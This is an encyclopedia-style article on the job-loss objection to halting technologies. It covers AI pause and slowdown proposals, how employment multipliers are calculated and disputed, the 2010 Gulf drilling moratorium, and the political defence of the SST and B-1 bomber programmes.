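# Job-loss and regional-economy objections to pausing or slowing technologies

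## What the objection says, and what an AI pause would stop

The job-loss objection is that halting a technology would put people out of work and damage the places that depend on it. Unions, employers, mayors and legislators have raised it against campaigns to cancel warplanes, scrap nuclear weapons, close reactors and ban asbestos. In 2026 it became part of the dispute over artificial intelligence (AI), as legislators and the heads of some AI companies called for a slower pace or a temporary stop.

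People who raise this objection usually just say that pausing or slowing a technology will eliminate jobs. That covers at least four claims, about particular workers, a town or region, an industry's skills, and the national economy. Each claim needs its own evidence, and answering one may not answer the other three.

### Four versions of the objection

The claim about workers is the narrowest and usually the easiest to document. When a plant or laboratory closes, its employees lose their wages. That loss counts against a halt only to the extent that they would otherwise have kept those wages. If the plant's orders were going to run out in two years anyway, the halt takes away two years of work. The objector also needs to show that these workers could not soon find comparable jobs at comparable pay. Even then, the loss may be a reason to compensate them rather than to continue the activity.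 This reply is weaker if the compensation is inadequate, and if nobody pays it, the workers bear the cost of a decision that others made.

A town can suffer heavy losses even when the country as a whole loses very little. Suppose a government cancels a missile made in a town of 20,000 people and spends the money on hospitals elsewhere. National employment may hardly change, but the town's assembly workers lose their jobs (direct jobs), the machine shops that supplied the plant lay people off (indirect jobs), and so do the restaurants where both groups spent their pay (induced jobs). The council collects less tax just as more people need its help. The objector has to show concentration, meaning that the activity provides a large share of local jobs or tax revenue and that few other employers lie within commuting distance. A large city could absorb the same number of layoffs much more easily.

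The claim about skills concerns what a country can make, and it doesn't depend on sympathy for the workers. Some abilities, such as designing a submarine or welding its hull, survive only through practice, and once a team scatters, a country may need years to assemble another. This is a reason against a halt only if the skills would decay, the country is likely to want them again, and there is no cheaper way to keep them, such as maintenance work or a small research programme. The claim is therefore strongest against a temporary stop, because a country that never wants the product again has little need of people who can make it, unless their skills have another use.

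A related and more common worry about pausing AI is that a country that stops will fall behind a rival that does not. Even some advocates of a halt accept that this would happen to a country acting alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They want a halt that covers every country, partly for that reason.

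Finally, an objector may say that the whole economy would slow as investment and share prices fall, households spend less, and people lose jobs in trades unrelated to the technology. To support this, the objector needs the net job loss, which is the number of jobs that end (the gross loss) minus the jobs that appear elsewhere as workers and money move. The objector also has to show that the technology is big enough to affect a national economy, which a single aircraft programme rarely is, and explain why lower interest rates or public spending would not make up the difference.

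### Two opposite fears about AI and jobs

Most of the technologies that campaigners have tried to stop raised only one kind of fear about jobs. AI is unusual because many people fear that AI itself will destroy jobs, while others fear that stopping it will.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in five years, according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. President Trump expressed a version of the opposite fear at the United Nations in September 2026, saying he was "not going to stifle growth" of something he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

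Both fears can be justified, because they concern different people at different times. A halt would first affect the people who build AI now, along with their suppliers and investors. Automation threatens people whose work AI could do later, most of whom have no connection with the industry. A fair count of the jobs at stake in a pause has to include both groups. It also has to allow for the workers whom existing models can already replace, because a pause on new models would not remove that ability.

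Economic growth can also rise without employment rising. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), economists writing for Anthropic's research institute, modelled three paths for the US economy up to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year. These are illustrations from a model, not forecasts, but they show a weakness in one common form of the objection. On the modest path, a pause would give up little growth from the use of AI and prevent little unemployment. On the extreme path, it would give up a great deal of growth, but much of that growth would come from machines doing what people did. That growth may still be a good reason to oppose a pause, but protecting jobs is a separate reason.

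### Who loses work under each kind of halt

A cancellation ends a project for good, often at short notice. All of its workers then look for new jobs at once in the same place, so the claim about the town is strongest in this case.

A phase-out is also permanent, but it follows a schedule. It may end just as many jobs as a cancellation would, but if the losses are spread over ten years, retirements and transfers can absorb a good part of them. Some of the remaining loss falls on people who are not counted in layoffs, such as school-leavers who would have found work at the plant.

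A pause is a temporary stop, with a date or a condition for resuming. It is called a moratorium when a public authority imposes it or the parties formally agree to it. What happens to workers depends largely on how long their employer will pay them to wait or can find them other work. Many employers could do this for six weeks, but hardly any could for five years. Construction workers and contractors have the least protection because employers hire them by the project. If nobody knows how to meet the condition for resuming, a pause may be no different from a cancellation for the people it puts out of work.

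A slowdown limits the pace of development without stopping it. It need not end any existing job, though companies may hire fewer people, and it can create work in testing and security. In a small example from late 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its work on capabilities. The reassigned staff stayed at the company. This is about the easiest case possible, since the delay was short and a rich company chose it freely, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a long, government-imposed halt.

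### What the AI proposals would stop

Proposals to pause or slow AI concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Most of these proposals depend on a distinction between training a model and using it. Training is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produces a new model. Engineers call running the finished model for customers inference, and this is what an office worker uses when working with an AI assistant. Stronger systems come mainly from training and from research into better methods.

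The best-known early proposal for an AI pause was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Its signatories, including Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general, and no leading company stopped. Later proposals have mostly targeted superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

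| Proposal | Kind of halt | What would stop | What would continue | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Pause | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | All other AI work and use | Six months or more |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Conditional ban | Development of superintelligence | AI short of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
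| Draft international agreement, November 2025 | Pause, perhaps for decades | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI | The danger has passed |
| AI 2040: Plan A, July 2026 | Pause, then slowdown | All new training runs, for a time | Use of existing models | Training resumes under shared rules; superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
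| Call to "pace the frontier", September 2026 | Slowdown | Nothing outright | Training and research, more slowly | No fixed date |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Permanent ban and a pause | Superintelligence for good; advanced development for a time | Less advanced AI | A regulator has rules in place (the pause only) |

Tens of thousands of people signed the October 2025 statement, a short declaration of principle. The following month, Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described what such a prohibition might look like in practice. Under their draft, governments would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This limit is low. By their own figures, two openly available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times as much. Runs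 above 10²² operations would need approval, and further training of older models would be limited to 10²³. Businesses could therefore keep the AI they have but could not expect it to improve much.

The draft would also restrict research, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, and a limit on computation alone would soon become ineffective. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. That rule would apply well beyond the few companies at the frontier.

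The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future that the group recommends but does not predict, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, the whole world pauses new training runs, and after long negotiations companies resume under a regime that obliges them to share their algorithms. The blogger expects inspectors to check that chips run only inference during the pause, which implies that people could keep using existing models. The group argues that a slower timeline would blunt mass job loss, according to Axios' *First look*. Unemployment still rises in the United States in the scenario, and the country responds with a "Citizen's Dividend", according to hardlyworking1. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, thinks the delay would give society more time to prepare.

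The September 2026 proposal is much more modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. President Trump dismissed the warnings.

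That November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposed instead a law with several measures to slow AI development, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported an objection from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI that nothing in the plan would keep progress from speeding up dramatically. If Yoon is right, the plan would do little for safety but would also threaten very few jobs.

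The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced eleven days after Amodei's first essay is at the other end of the range. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' official summary, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would forbid companies to deploy such a system as well as to develop one. The definition matters for jobs because, read broadly, it could cover models already in commercial use. The bill would then take away tools that businesses already use, which none of the other five proposals sets out to do.

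The workers most directly exposed to an AI pause are the people who train frontier models and look for better ways to train them. Scher and colleagues estimate that "likely only thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the skills for the research they would restrict. They made that estimate to show that inspectors could keep track of everyone, not to forecast layoffs, and some of these people could move to permitted work on specialised AI. Still, the estimate suggests that the direct loss of research jobs would be small compared with an industrial closure.

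The estimate leaves out everyone who makes chips or builds data centers. Existing chips could keep running under the draft agreement, but companies order new ones partly because they expect to train larger models, and a ceiling on training would remove that reason. The agreement's authors accept that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The size of those costs depends on how much of the current building boom serves training and how much serves customers who already use AI.

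## How job-loss figures are calculated and disputed

Most job-loss figures in these disputes come from models. Analysts can count the people on the payroll of a plant or programme, but they have to estimate how many other jobs depend on that payroll and what would have happened without the halt. Two competent analysts can therefore publish very different numbers for the same closure.

### From a payroll to a headline figure

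Job-loss figures usually come from an input-output model, which starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar of output. A missile plant buys circuit boards and steel, the steelworks buys ore and electricity, and so on. Each round of purchases is smaller than the one before, because some of the money goes into savings or leaves the region. The sum of all the rounds is the output that depends on the plant's sales.

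In the notation economists use, *f* is the list of sales to final customers, *A* is the table of purchases per dollar of output, and *x* is the total output of each industry. Output has to cover both final sales and the purchases that industries make from each other:

x = f + Ax, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

Here *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. Multiplying each industry's output by the number of workers it employs per dollar, *e*, turns output into jobs:

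total jobs = e (I − A)⁻¹ f

This covers direct and indirect jobs. To add induced jobs, the modeller treats households as another industry in the table, one that sells labour and buys groceries and haircuts. *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis* (Bess and Ambargis, 2011), a guide for users of the official American model, calls multipliers without household spending Type I and those with it Type II. An employment multiplier is total jobs divided by direct jobs.

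In this invented example, a missile plant employs 1,000 people and sells $200 million of missiles a year. It spends 30 cents of every dollar of sales on goods from suppliers in the region, or $60 million in all. The suppliers spend 20 cents of every dollar of their sales on goods from one another, so their total sales are $60 million ÷ (1 − 0.2), or $75 million. They employ eight people per $1 million of sales, which makes 600 indirect jobs.

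The plant and its suppliers now have 1,600 workers, who earn $60,000 each, or $96 million in total, and spend half of it locally. That $48 million grows to $60 million because every dollar of local consumer sales leads to a further 20 cents of sales. Shops and other local services employ 15 people per $1 million of sales, which makes 900 induced jobs. The total is 2,500 jobs, and the Type II multiplier is 2.5.

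The union can say that closing the plant would eliminate 2,500 jobs, and a campaigner can answer that only 1,000 people work there. Both figures are gross losses. To find the net loss, an analyst needs a baseline, which is a forecast of employment without the halt. If orders were already falling and 40% of the work would have ended within three years anyway, the halt causes 1,500 of the 2,500 job losses. If, over those three years, other employers also move into the empty buildings, hire some of the workers and create 1,100 jobs that would not otherwise exist, the net loss is 400.

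| Reported loss (invented example) | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 12,500 | Job-years: 2,500 jobs for five years, if the plant had five years of full orders |
| 2,500 | Direct, indirect and induced jobs, gross |
| 1,600 | Direct and indirect jobs, gross |
| 1,000 | Direct jobs, gross |
| 400 | Net loss in the region after three years, with falling orders |

A job-year is one job lasting one year, a sensible unit for a contract or building project that will end. A press release that shortens "12,500 job-years" to "12,500 jobs" misleads readers. Net figures can also mislead, because a region with a net loss of 400 jobs may contain 1,000 people who lost theirs, and some of the new jobs may have gone to others.

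### Why multipliers tend to run high

In a guide written at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), Bess and Ambargis say that many analysts treat input-output results as upper bounds. The main reason is that the model assumes fixed prices and no shortage of workers. In the model, a factory that expands can hire everyone it needs at the going wage without taking workers from other employers. When a factory closes, the same assumption means that no other employer hires the workers it lays off. That is roughly true in a deep recession but badly wrong near full employment, when other firms are short of staff.

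The model also gives only the difference between two settled states of the economy, not how long the change takes. It counts someone who works four hours a week the same as someone who works forty. The underlying table can be old as well. The BEA multipliers now on sale combine regional data for 2024 with national purchasing patterns from 2017.

Two of the guide's warnings apply directly to halts. First, if a tractor maker lays off 100 people, a Type II multiplier treats all their wages as lost to local shops, though unemployment benefits would replace part of the money. Bess and Ambargis therefore suggest Type I as the more cautious choice. Second, subtracting an industry's entire output would change the local economy so much that the old purchasing patterns would no longer describe it. Anyone forecasting the effects of a phase-out is likely to run into this problem, because a phase-out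 removes an entire industry. Bess and Ambargis recommend simply looking up how many people the industry employs and what it pays them.

Job-loss figures can be too low because the official model includes effects on suppliers but not on customers. If a reactor closes and electricity becomes more expensive, a nearby smelter may cut jobs, and the multiplier will not include those losses. This omission matters little for a missile, whose only customer is the government, but it could matter a good deal for a technology that many other businesses use.

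The size of the multiplier is also in dispute. Bivens (2019), in *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy*, published some of the largest in common use. For every 100 direct jobs in durable manufacturing, such as cars and machinery, he calculated 289 supplier jobs and 455 induced jobs. The induced jobs include public employees paid from the workers' taxes. By these figures, a factory closure that puts 1,000 people out of work would eliminate another 7,441 jobs across the country. The Alliance for American Manufacturing supported the research.

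Much of that result depends on counting per worker. By the same method, a shopping mall with 1,000 employees supports only 1,221 other jobs, so the factory looks six times as important. But factories sell far more per worker than shops do. When Bivens instead calculated the effect of a $1 million fall in demand, the total loss was 18.3 jobs for durable manufacturing and 20.5 for retail, so an advocate for either industry can choose the measure that makes it look more important.

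Economists can also measure multipliers from actual changes in employment. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Realistic Local Job Multipliers*, studied American areas whose specialised industries grew because national demand for their products rose. For every 100 new jobs in those industries, another 40 appeared almost at once, rising to 90 after two years. Wages and land prices then rose, other employers held back on hiring, and only about 50 of the extra jobs remained after five years. The long-run multiplier was 1.5, below the 2.0 or more that local officials commonly claim.

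The multiplier also depends on the size of the area studied. Bartik and Sotherland found a long-run multiplier of 1.1 for a county, 1.5 for a commuting area and 1.9 for a state, so the same 1,000 jobs can become 1,100 in a county estimate or 1,900 in a state estimate. The commuting-area multiplier rose to 1.6 where fewer people of working age had jobs, and to 2.9 for high-tech jobs in places that already had a strong high-tech cluster. An AI company in San Francisco would belong in that last group, so the general figure of 1.5 may be too low there.

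These figures measure the effects of growth, and a closure may not have an equal and opposite effect. *Big plant closures and local employment* (Jofre-Monseny, Sánchez-Vidal and Viladecans-Marsal, 2017) studied 45 factories in Spain whose owners moved production abroad between 2001 and 2006. The median closure eliminated 264 jobs. The study compared each place with up to four others that had similar employment beforehand. For every job cut at a plant, local employment in the same industry fell by only 0.6 to 0.7 jobs, because existing firms expanded and a few new ones opened. The study found no job losses in other local industries, so the measured multiplier was below one.

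Spain's economy was growing by about 3% a year at the time, and the average closure affected only about 3% of local jobs. Jofre-Monseny and colleagues warn that their result may not hold where a plant dominates its town. They also cite two studies of closed American military bases that found net job losses about equal to the number of jobs on the base. In Canada, however, *Cultural and public services as factors of city resilience* reports sizable job losses in other local industries and slower population growth, especially among the young, after closures and cutbacks at big manufacturing plants from 2001 to 2017.

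Together, the measurements suggest that a campaigner who counts only direct jobs will often come closer to the eventual net loss than an industry that multiplies them by three or more. The exceptions are cases where one employer dominates, the economy is weak, or related firms are tightly clustered.

### A forecast tested: the 2010 drilling moratorium

Few halts have been sudden and well documented enough to test a job-loss forecast. The best-known American case began on 20 April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in the country's history. At the end of May, the Obama administration imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. It stopped work on 33 exploratory wells but let existing wells keep producing. A federal judge blocked the order in June, the Interior Department issued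 a new one in July, and the government lifted it in October, some weeks early.

Forecasts of the damage appeared within weeks. Louisiana's economic development department warned that the state could lose more than 20,000 existing and potential jobs if the halt was prolonged. The Institute for Energy Research, which favours oil and gas production, published Joseph Mason's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010). Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, forecast billions of dollars in lost economic activity in the Gulf and the loss of about 8,200 jobs in the Gulf states and 12,000 nationwide.

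The government's first estimate was higher than Mason's. Interior Department officials expected about 9,450 direct job losses and 13,800 indirect and induced ones, or roughly 23,000 in all, which implies a multiplier of about 2.5. In September a federal interagency report cut this to between 8,000 and 12,000 jobs and described the losses as temporary. One reason for the change was that drilling companies had kept many of their crews and used the time for maintenance, which the first estimate had not allowed for. A skilled crew is expensive to replace, so a company that expects to drill again in six months has good reason to keep paying it.

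In *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014), the economist Joseph Aldy later estimated what had happened to employment and wages. Aldy had worked on energy policy in the Obama White House when the moratorium began, so he was not a disinterested party, but he used public employment data that anyone could re-examine. He made a difference-in-differences comparison, taking the change in employment and wages in Gulf Coast counties after April 2010 and subtracting the change over the same period in counties that the spill and moratorium had not directly affected. This should cancel out anything that affected both groups, such as the slow national recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. Because nobody had foreseen the explosion, employers could not have adjusted to it in advance.

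Aldy found that employment and wages rose in Louisiana's coastal parishes (the state's name for its counties) relative to the comparison group, including in the oil-intensive ones. The forecasts had implied that these parishes would lose jobs relative to that group, and that those most dependent on oil would lose the most. The clearest losses were in Florida, which had no offshore drilling to stop, especially along the part of its Gulf coast south of the Panhandle.

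But Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the moratorium and the cleanup. At its peak, the cleanup employed more than 45,000 people around the Gulf, about twice the highest official forecast of job losses from the moratorium. BP, the oil company responsible for the well, also paid billions of dollars in compensation to people and businesses. The moratorium could therefore have destroyed as many jobs as the Interior Department predicted without total employment falling.

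Some of Aldy's other results suggest that cleanup spending hid losses. Hotel employment, sales tax receipts and air arrivals all rose in the oil-intensive parishes, as one would expect if response crews and contractors were filling the hotels. The Florida counties with the clearest losses were mostly far from the main cleanup operations, but they still lost tourists. Those counties had no drilling industry, so their losses cannot show what the moratorium alone would have done to Louisiana.

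The study therefore refutes the prediction that Louisiana's coastal economy would shrink in 2010, but not the narrower claim that the moratorium eliminated drilling jobs. Some of those losses may have appeared elsewhere, since many rig workers commute from other parishes and states. The drilling companies' behaviour is the strongest evidence that the first forecasts were too high, and it does not depend on the cleanup. This evidence applies only to a short halt with an expected end.

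### The reply that other spending creates more jobs

Opponents of military programmes often accept the gross figure and argue that the same money would employ more people elsewhere. They usually cite a series of studies that began with *The U.S. Employment Effects of Military and Domestic Spending Priorities* (2007), by Robert Pollin and Heidi Garrett-Peltier of the Political Economy Research Institute (PERI) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Garrett-Peltier, now publishing as Heidi Peltier, has continued the comparison for Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, most recently in *The Employment Impacts of Cuts to Federal Spending* (2025).

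Their method is the input-output model described above, run once for each kind of spending.

| Jobs per $1 million of US spending | Pollin and Garrett-Peltier, 2011, with induced jobs | Brown University, 2017, direct and indirect | Peltier, 2025, direct and indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 11.2 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Health care | 17.2 | 14.3 | 8.9 |
| Education, all levels | 26.7 | – | 13.2 |
| Elementary and secondary schools | – | 19.2 | 17.6 |
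| Clean energy | 16.8 | – | 6.0 to 7.9 |
| Infrastructure | – | – | 7.5 |
| Tax cuts that households spend | 15.1 | – | – |

The first column is higher partly because it includes induced jobs, so a campaigner who compared a 2011 figure for schools with a 2025 figure for the military would be comparing different things. The last two columns count the same kinds of job, but the figures still fall from one to the next, probably in large part because pay and prices rose, so $1 million bought less labour. The ranking has been stable, with the military last every time.

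Peltier gives three reasons why one kind of spending supports more jobs than another. The first is the share that goes to wages rather than equipment, and weapons programmes need a lot of equipment. The second is the share that stays in the country, since some military spending goes to foreign suppliers and overseas bases. The third is pay, because a given sum employs fewer people when each of them earns more. In her example, moving $1 billion from the military to education would end about 5,000 jobs and create 13,000, a net gain of 8,000. Cutting the military by $1 billion and giving education only half of that would still produce a net gain of about 1,500 jobs.

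Lower pay is the weakest of these reasons as an argument for switching. In its summary of the 2009 study, PERI acknowledges that education yields more jobs partly because education workers earn less. The extreme case in Peltier's detailed figures is home health care, which supports 15.4 jobs per $1 million, twice as many as hospitals. Few missile workers would see a move into home care as a gain. Comparing total wages instead of jobs would shrink the advantage of civilian spending, though some of it would probably remain because of the other two reasons.

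Job figures also vary within the military budget. By Peltier's count, federal defence spending, which includes soldiers' pay, supports 4.8 jobs per $1 million. Guided missile manufacturing supports 4.7 and tank manufacturing 3.9. Manufacturing engines and parts for missiles and spacecraft supports 7.1, more than wind or solar power does. A campaign against one weapon should use the figure for that weapon's industry rather than the military average.

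Other methods give quite different absolute numbers. *Breaking Down the US Employment Multiplier Using Micro-Level Data* (2025), which matches defence contracts to employment records, puts the cost at about $290,000 per job-year, or 3.4 job-years per $1 million. At first the contracts drew workers away from other firms, and wider gains took up to three years to appear. The Richmond Fed's *Impacts of Government Spending Changes on Local Economies*, which surveys studies of public spending in general, gives a range of 10 to 30 local jobs per $1 million. These two results differ by more than almost any two sectors in Peltier's table. Her ranking may well be right, since all her figures come from one method, but the exact differences deserve less confidence.

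A larger difficulty is that the savings may not be spent on anything else. The comparison assumes that a legislature that cancels a bomber will use the money to hire teachers, but it votes on the two separately. Stephanie Savell, who also works on Costs of War, acknowledged in an interview for Ocean State Media's *True cost of Iran war far exceeds Pentagon's $25 billion claim* that some people would rather use the savings to reduce the deficit. Peltier herself notes that the United States has paid for its wars since 2001 by borrowing. If the government just borrows less, any new jobs have to come indirectly, through lower interest rates or taxes. How many appear, and how soon, depends on the economy and the central bank, neither of which is in the model.

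Even if the money is spent on something else, the new jobs may be far from the old ones and may suit different people. A 55-year-old machinist would need years of training, and would have to sell a house, to take a teaching job 500 miles away. PERI's *De-Militarizing the Federal Budget and Recalibrating the Labor Market* proposes help with relocation and grants to the regions that depend most on the military. These measures would cost less than 1% as much as the new civilian programmes it recommends.

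The reply is weaker still when the halted activity is private. Congress controls the money it saves by cancelling a missile, but it would not control what an oil company saved by not drilling, or what investors withheld from AI training if the government paused it. The company or investors could put the money into another industry, invest it abroad or hold it in cash. Anyone who claims that halting private work would create jobs elsewhere therefore has to show where the owners would put the money, which can't be learned from a table of jobs per $1 million of public spending.

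## How jobs protect weapons and aircraft programmes from cancellation

Even when cancelling a weapon would raise employment overall, the people who would lose work usually have more influence over the decision than the people who would gain it. Contractors and unions know this and organise accordingly. They still sometimes lose, as they did in the United States over a supersonic airliner in 1971, the B-1 bomber in 1977 and the F-22 fighter in 2009, of which only the B-1 was later revived.

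### Why a few losers can outweigh many winners

In the 1970s Clergy and Laity Concerned, a religious peace group, calculated that the B-1 bomber would cost the average wage earner $1,108.43. Ragan (1979) reproduced the group's leaflet in a study of the publicity for and against the plane, in *The Pros and Cons of National Defense*. Taxpayers would have paid that sum over many years, and few would have changed their vote to save it. Machinists at Rockwell, the company developing the bomber, knew they could lose their whole salaries if it was cancelled. The people whom the government might have hired as nurses with the savings could not know who they were, so they had no reason to write to Congress. Political scientists call this pattern concentrated losses and diffuse gains.

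A national poll that Rockwell commissioned in 1976 found 57% of people in favour of the B-1 bomber and 16% against, but 62% either had no opinion about postponing it or were willing to let their representative decide. When constituents are this indifferent, their representative is free to listen to the few who care a great deal.

A contractor can give more representatives a stake in a programme by placing subcontracts in many districts. Opalo's *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States* quotes the journalist James Fallows, who explained that a $10 million contract in one district wins one representative's support, and two $5 million contracts in two districts are twice as good. Franklin Spinney, a veteran critic of Pentagon buying, calls the practice "political engineering", according to the watchdog group POGO. The economic effect is weaker than the political one.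 *Subcontracting in Federal Spending*, which matches defence subcontracts to individual firms, finds that subcontracts move a substantial share of the money to other regions but do much less for a local economy per dollar than the main contracts do.

Employers and unions that fight over pay still both want to keep an order. The union helps mainly inside Congress, where it can reach members who distrust the company. It seems to have helped less with the public. When Rockwell's pollsters asked whom people would believe about the B-1, a union leader came last of 14 sources, at 22%, while the company scored 49%.

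Richard Kazis and Richard Grossman, who worked for Environmentalists for Full Employment, called the harsher form of this pressure "job blackmail" in their 1982 book *Fear at Work: Job Blackmail, Labor, and the Environment*. Job blackmail is an employer's threat to close or move if workers insist on safer conditions or a government limits pollution. Bello (1983), in *Beyond the Myths of Environmental Regulation*, read the book as a rebuttal of the arguments business had used to keep unions from joining environmentalists. Abbey (1988), in *Book Review*, called the technique "old, simple, firmly established".

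A factory owner who threatens to close rather than install pollution filters may be bluffing, because the owner could pay for the filters and stay open. A weapons contractor has less need to bluff, because the government is usually its only customer and the work ends if the government stops buying. But the contractor can exaggerate how many jobs depend on the order and how little other work is available to the people who hold them.

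### The supersonic transport and the Seattle slump

The supersonic transport, or SST, was a planned American rival to the British-French airliner Concorde. Boeing was building two prototypes in Seattle and General Electric was making the engines. The federal government had spent $864 million by March 1971, according to a news report in the archive Papers Past. Opponents objected to the cost and the noise, and some feared damage to the ozone layer.

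The Nixon administration, the unions and the manufacturers all pressed Congress to keep funding the supersonic transport (SST). Nixon personally lobbied undecided senators until the vote, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. The House voted by a margin of about a dozen to end the funding, and the Senate agreed six days later by 51 to 46.

The warnings of direct job losses were roughly right. Boeing said after the vote that it would have to lay off about 7,000 people, and General Electric expected to cut 1,600 jobs, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bid to save aviation jobs*. HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington State history, puts the layoffs at 7,500. The administration tried to revive the aircraft in May, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37. Senators then voted 92 to 3 to make termination payments to the manufacturers and the airlines that had invested, according to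 The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). To help workers, Senator Edmund Muskie proposed giving companies that had lost government work priority for $100 million of transport research, according to the Congressional Record.

The SST vote caused at most a small part of the slump in Seattle, though it is easy to blame because it came near the bottom. Boeing employed about 100,000 people in the area in 1967 and fewer than 40,000 in 1971, and most of the lost jobs had gone before Congress voted. Even if all 7,500 SST layoffs had been in Seattle, they would have made up only about an eighth of the losses.

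Most of the rest came from falling airliner orders. Airlines had bought heavily in the 1960s and then had too many seats, just as Boeing was finishing the expensive development of its 747. The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* attributes the Boeing layoffs to this downturn and says the aerospace recession was worst on the commercial side. Military and space work was also shrinking. Nationwide, aerospace production jobs fell from nearly 800,000 to just over 400,000, and the number of scientists and engineers fell from 235,000 in 1968 to 145,000 in 1972.

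An eighth may understate the harm, though. The SST workers lost their jobs when almost nobody in the region was hiring people with their skills, and a layoff harms a worker more at such a time. On the other hand, the jobs might not have lasted. Congress was paying for two prototypes, and a permanent industry would have needed airlines to buy the finished aircraft. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. The American plane might have sold better, but decades of production would have depended on customers who had not yet paid.

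### The B-1 bomber, cancelled and revived

The B-1 bomber was meant to replace the B-52 and reach Soviet targets by flying fast and low. Rockwell won the contract in 1970, and in 1974 the plane looked safe from cancellation. But the votes against it worried the Air Force and Rockwell, and they began to meet secretly in the Pentagon to plan their lobbying.

In these meetings, according to Kotz's *The Chesapeake Bay Goose Hunt, the Beautiful Secretary, and Other Ways*, Air Force officers and company lobbyists went through the members of Congress one by one and matched each with the person most likely to win that member's vote. They assigned Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee to the lobbyist for Avco, which had a subcontract worth up to $1 billion to build the wings in Nashville. Other members heard from the president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), which also represented aircraft workers.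 The programme eventually gave work to 5,200 companies in 48 states.

In August 1976 Rockwell also asked supervisors to hand every employee an information pack and to provide paper, envelopes and stamps for letters to Congress. The company later thanked staff on its bulletin boards for more than 80,000 letters. At a congressman's request, it produced a state-by-state analysis of the jobs that the B-1 would create.

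But the unions were divided. The UAW, with about 1.5 million members, supported the bomber. The oil and chemical workers' union and the West Coast longshoremen joined the coalition against it, and the main union of state and local government employees bought advertisements listing the hospitals and police officers that the price of one B-1 would pay for. None of the opposing unions depended on the plane, and the public employees could expect to gain from more civilian spending. A leaflet from Clergy and Laity Concerned, reproduced by Ragan, estimated that moving $1 billion from the bomber to social programmes would produce a net gain of 30,000 jobs or more. Pollin and Garrett-Peltier later made a similar comparison using input-output tables.

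Jimmy Carter promised during the 1976 campaign to stop the B-1 bomber, and he cancelled production on 30 June 1977. He argued that cruise missiles launched from existing B-52s would do the same job for less money. About 40,000 people were working on the B-1, according to Time's *Carter's Big Decision*, though many could probably have found other military work.

Gordon Adams, who lobbied against the B-1 bomber and later oversaw military budgets in the Clinton White House, argues in Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber* that a weapon survives when a military service, a contractor and the relevant committees of Congress all want it. He calls this alliance the "iron triangle". In 1977 the Air Force had a shrinking budget and cared more about two new fighters, the F-15 and F-16, so it did not press the White House hard to keep the B-1. Even without strong Air Force pressure,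 Congress took until the following February to finish the cancellation. The table draws on Kotz and on the roll-call database Voteview.

| Date | Chamber | Question | For the B-1 | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | House | End the programme | 309 | 94 | Kotz |
| 1974 | Senate | Halve the development money | – | 31 | Kotz |
| September 1977 | House | Drop new production money | 199 | 202 | Voteview |
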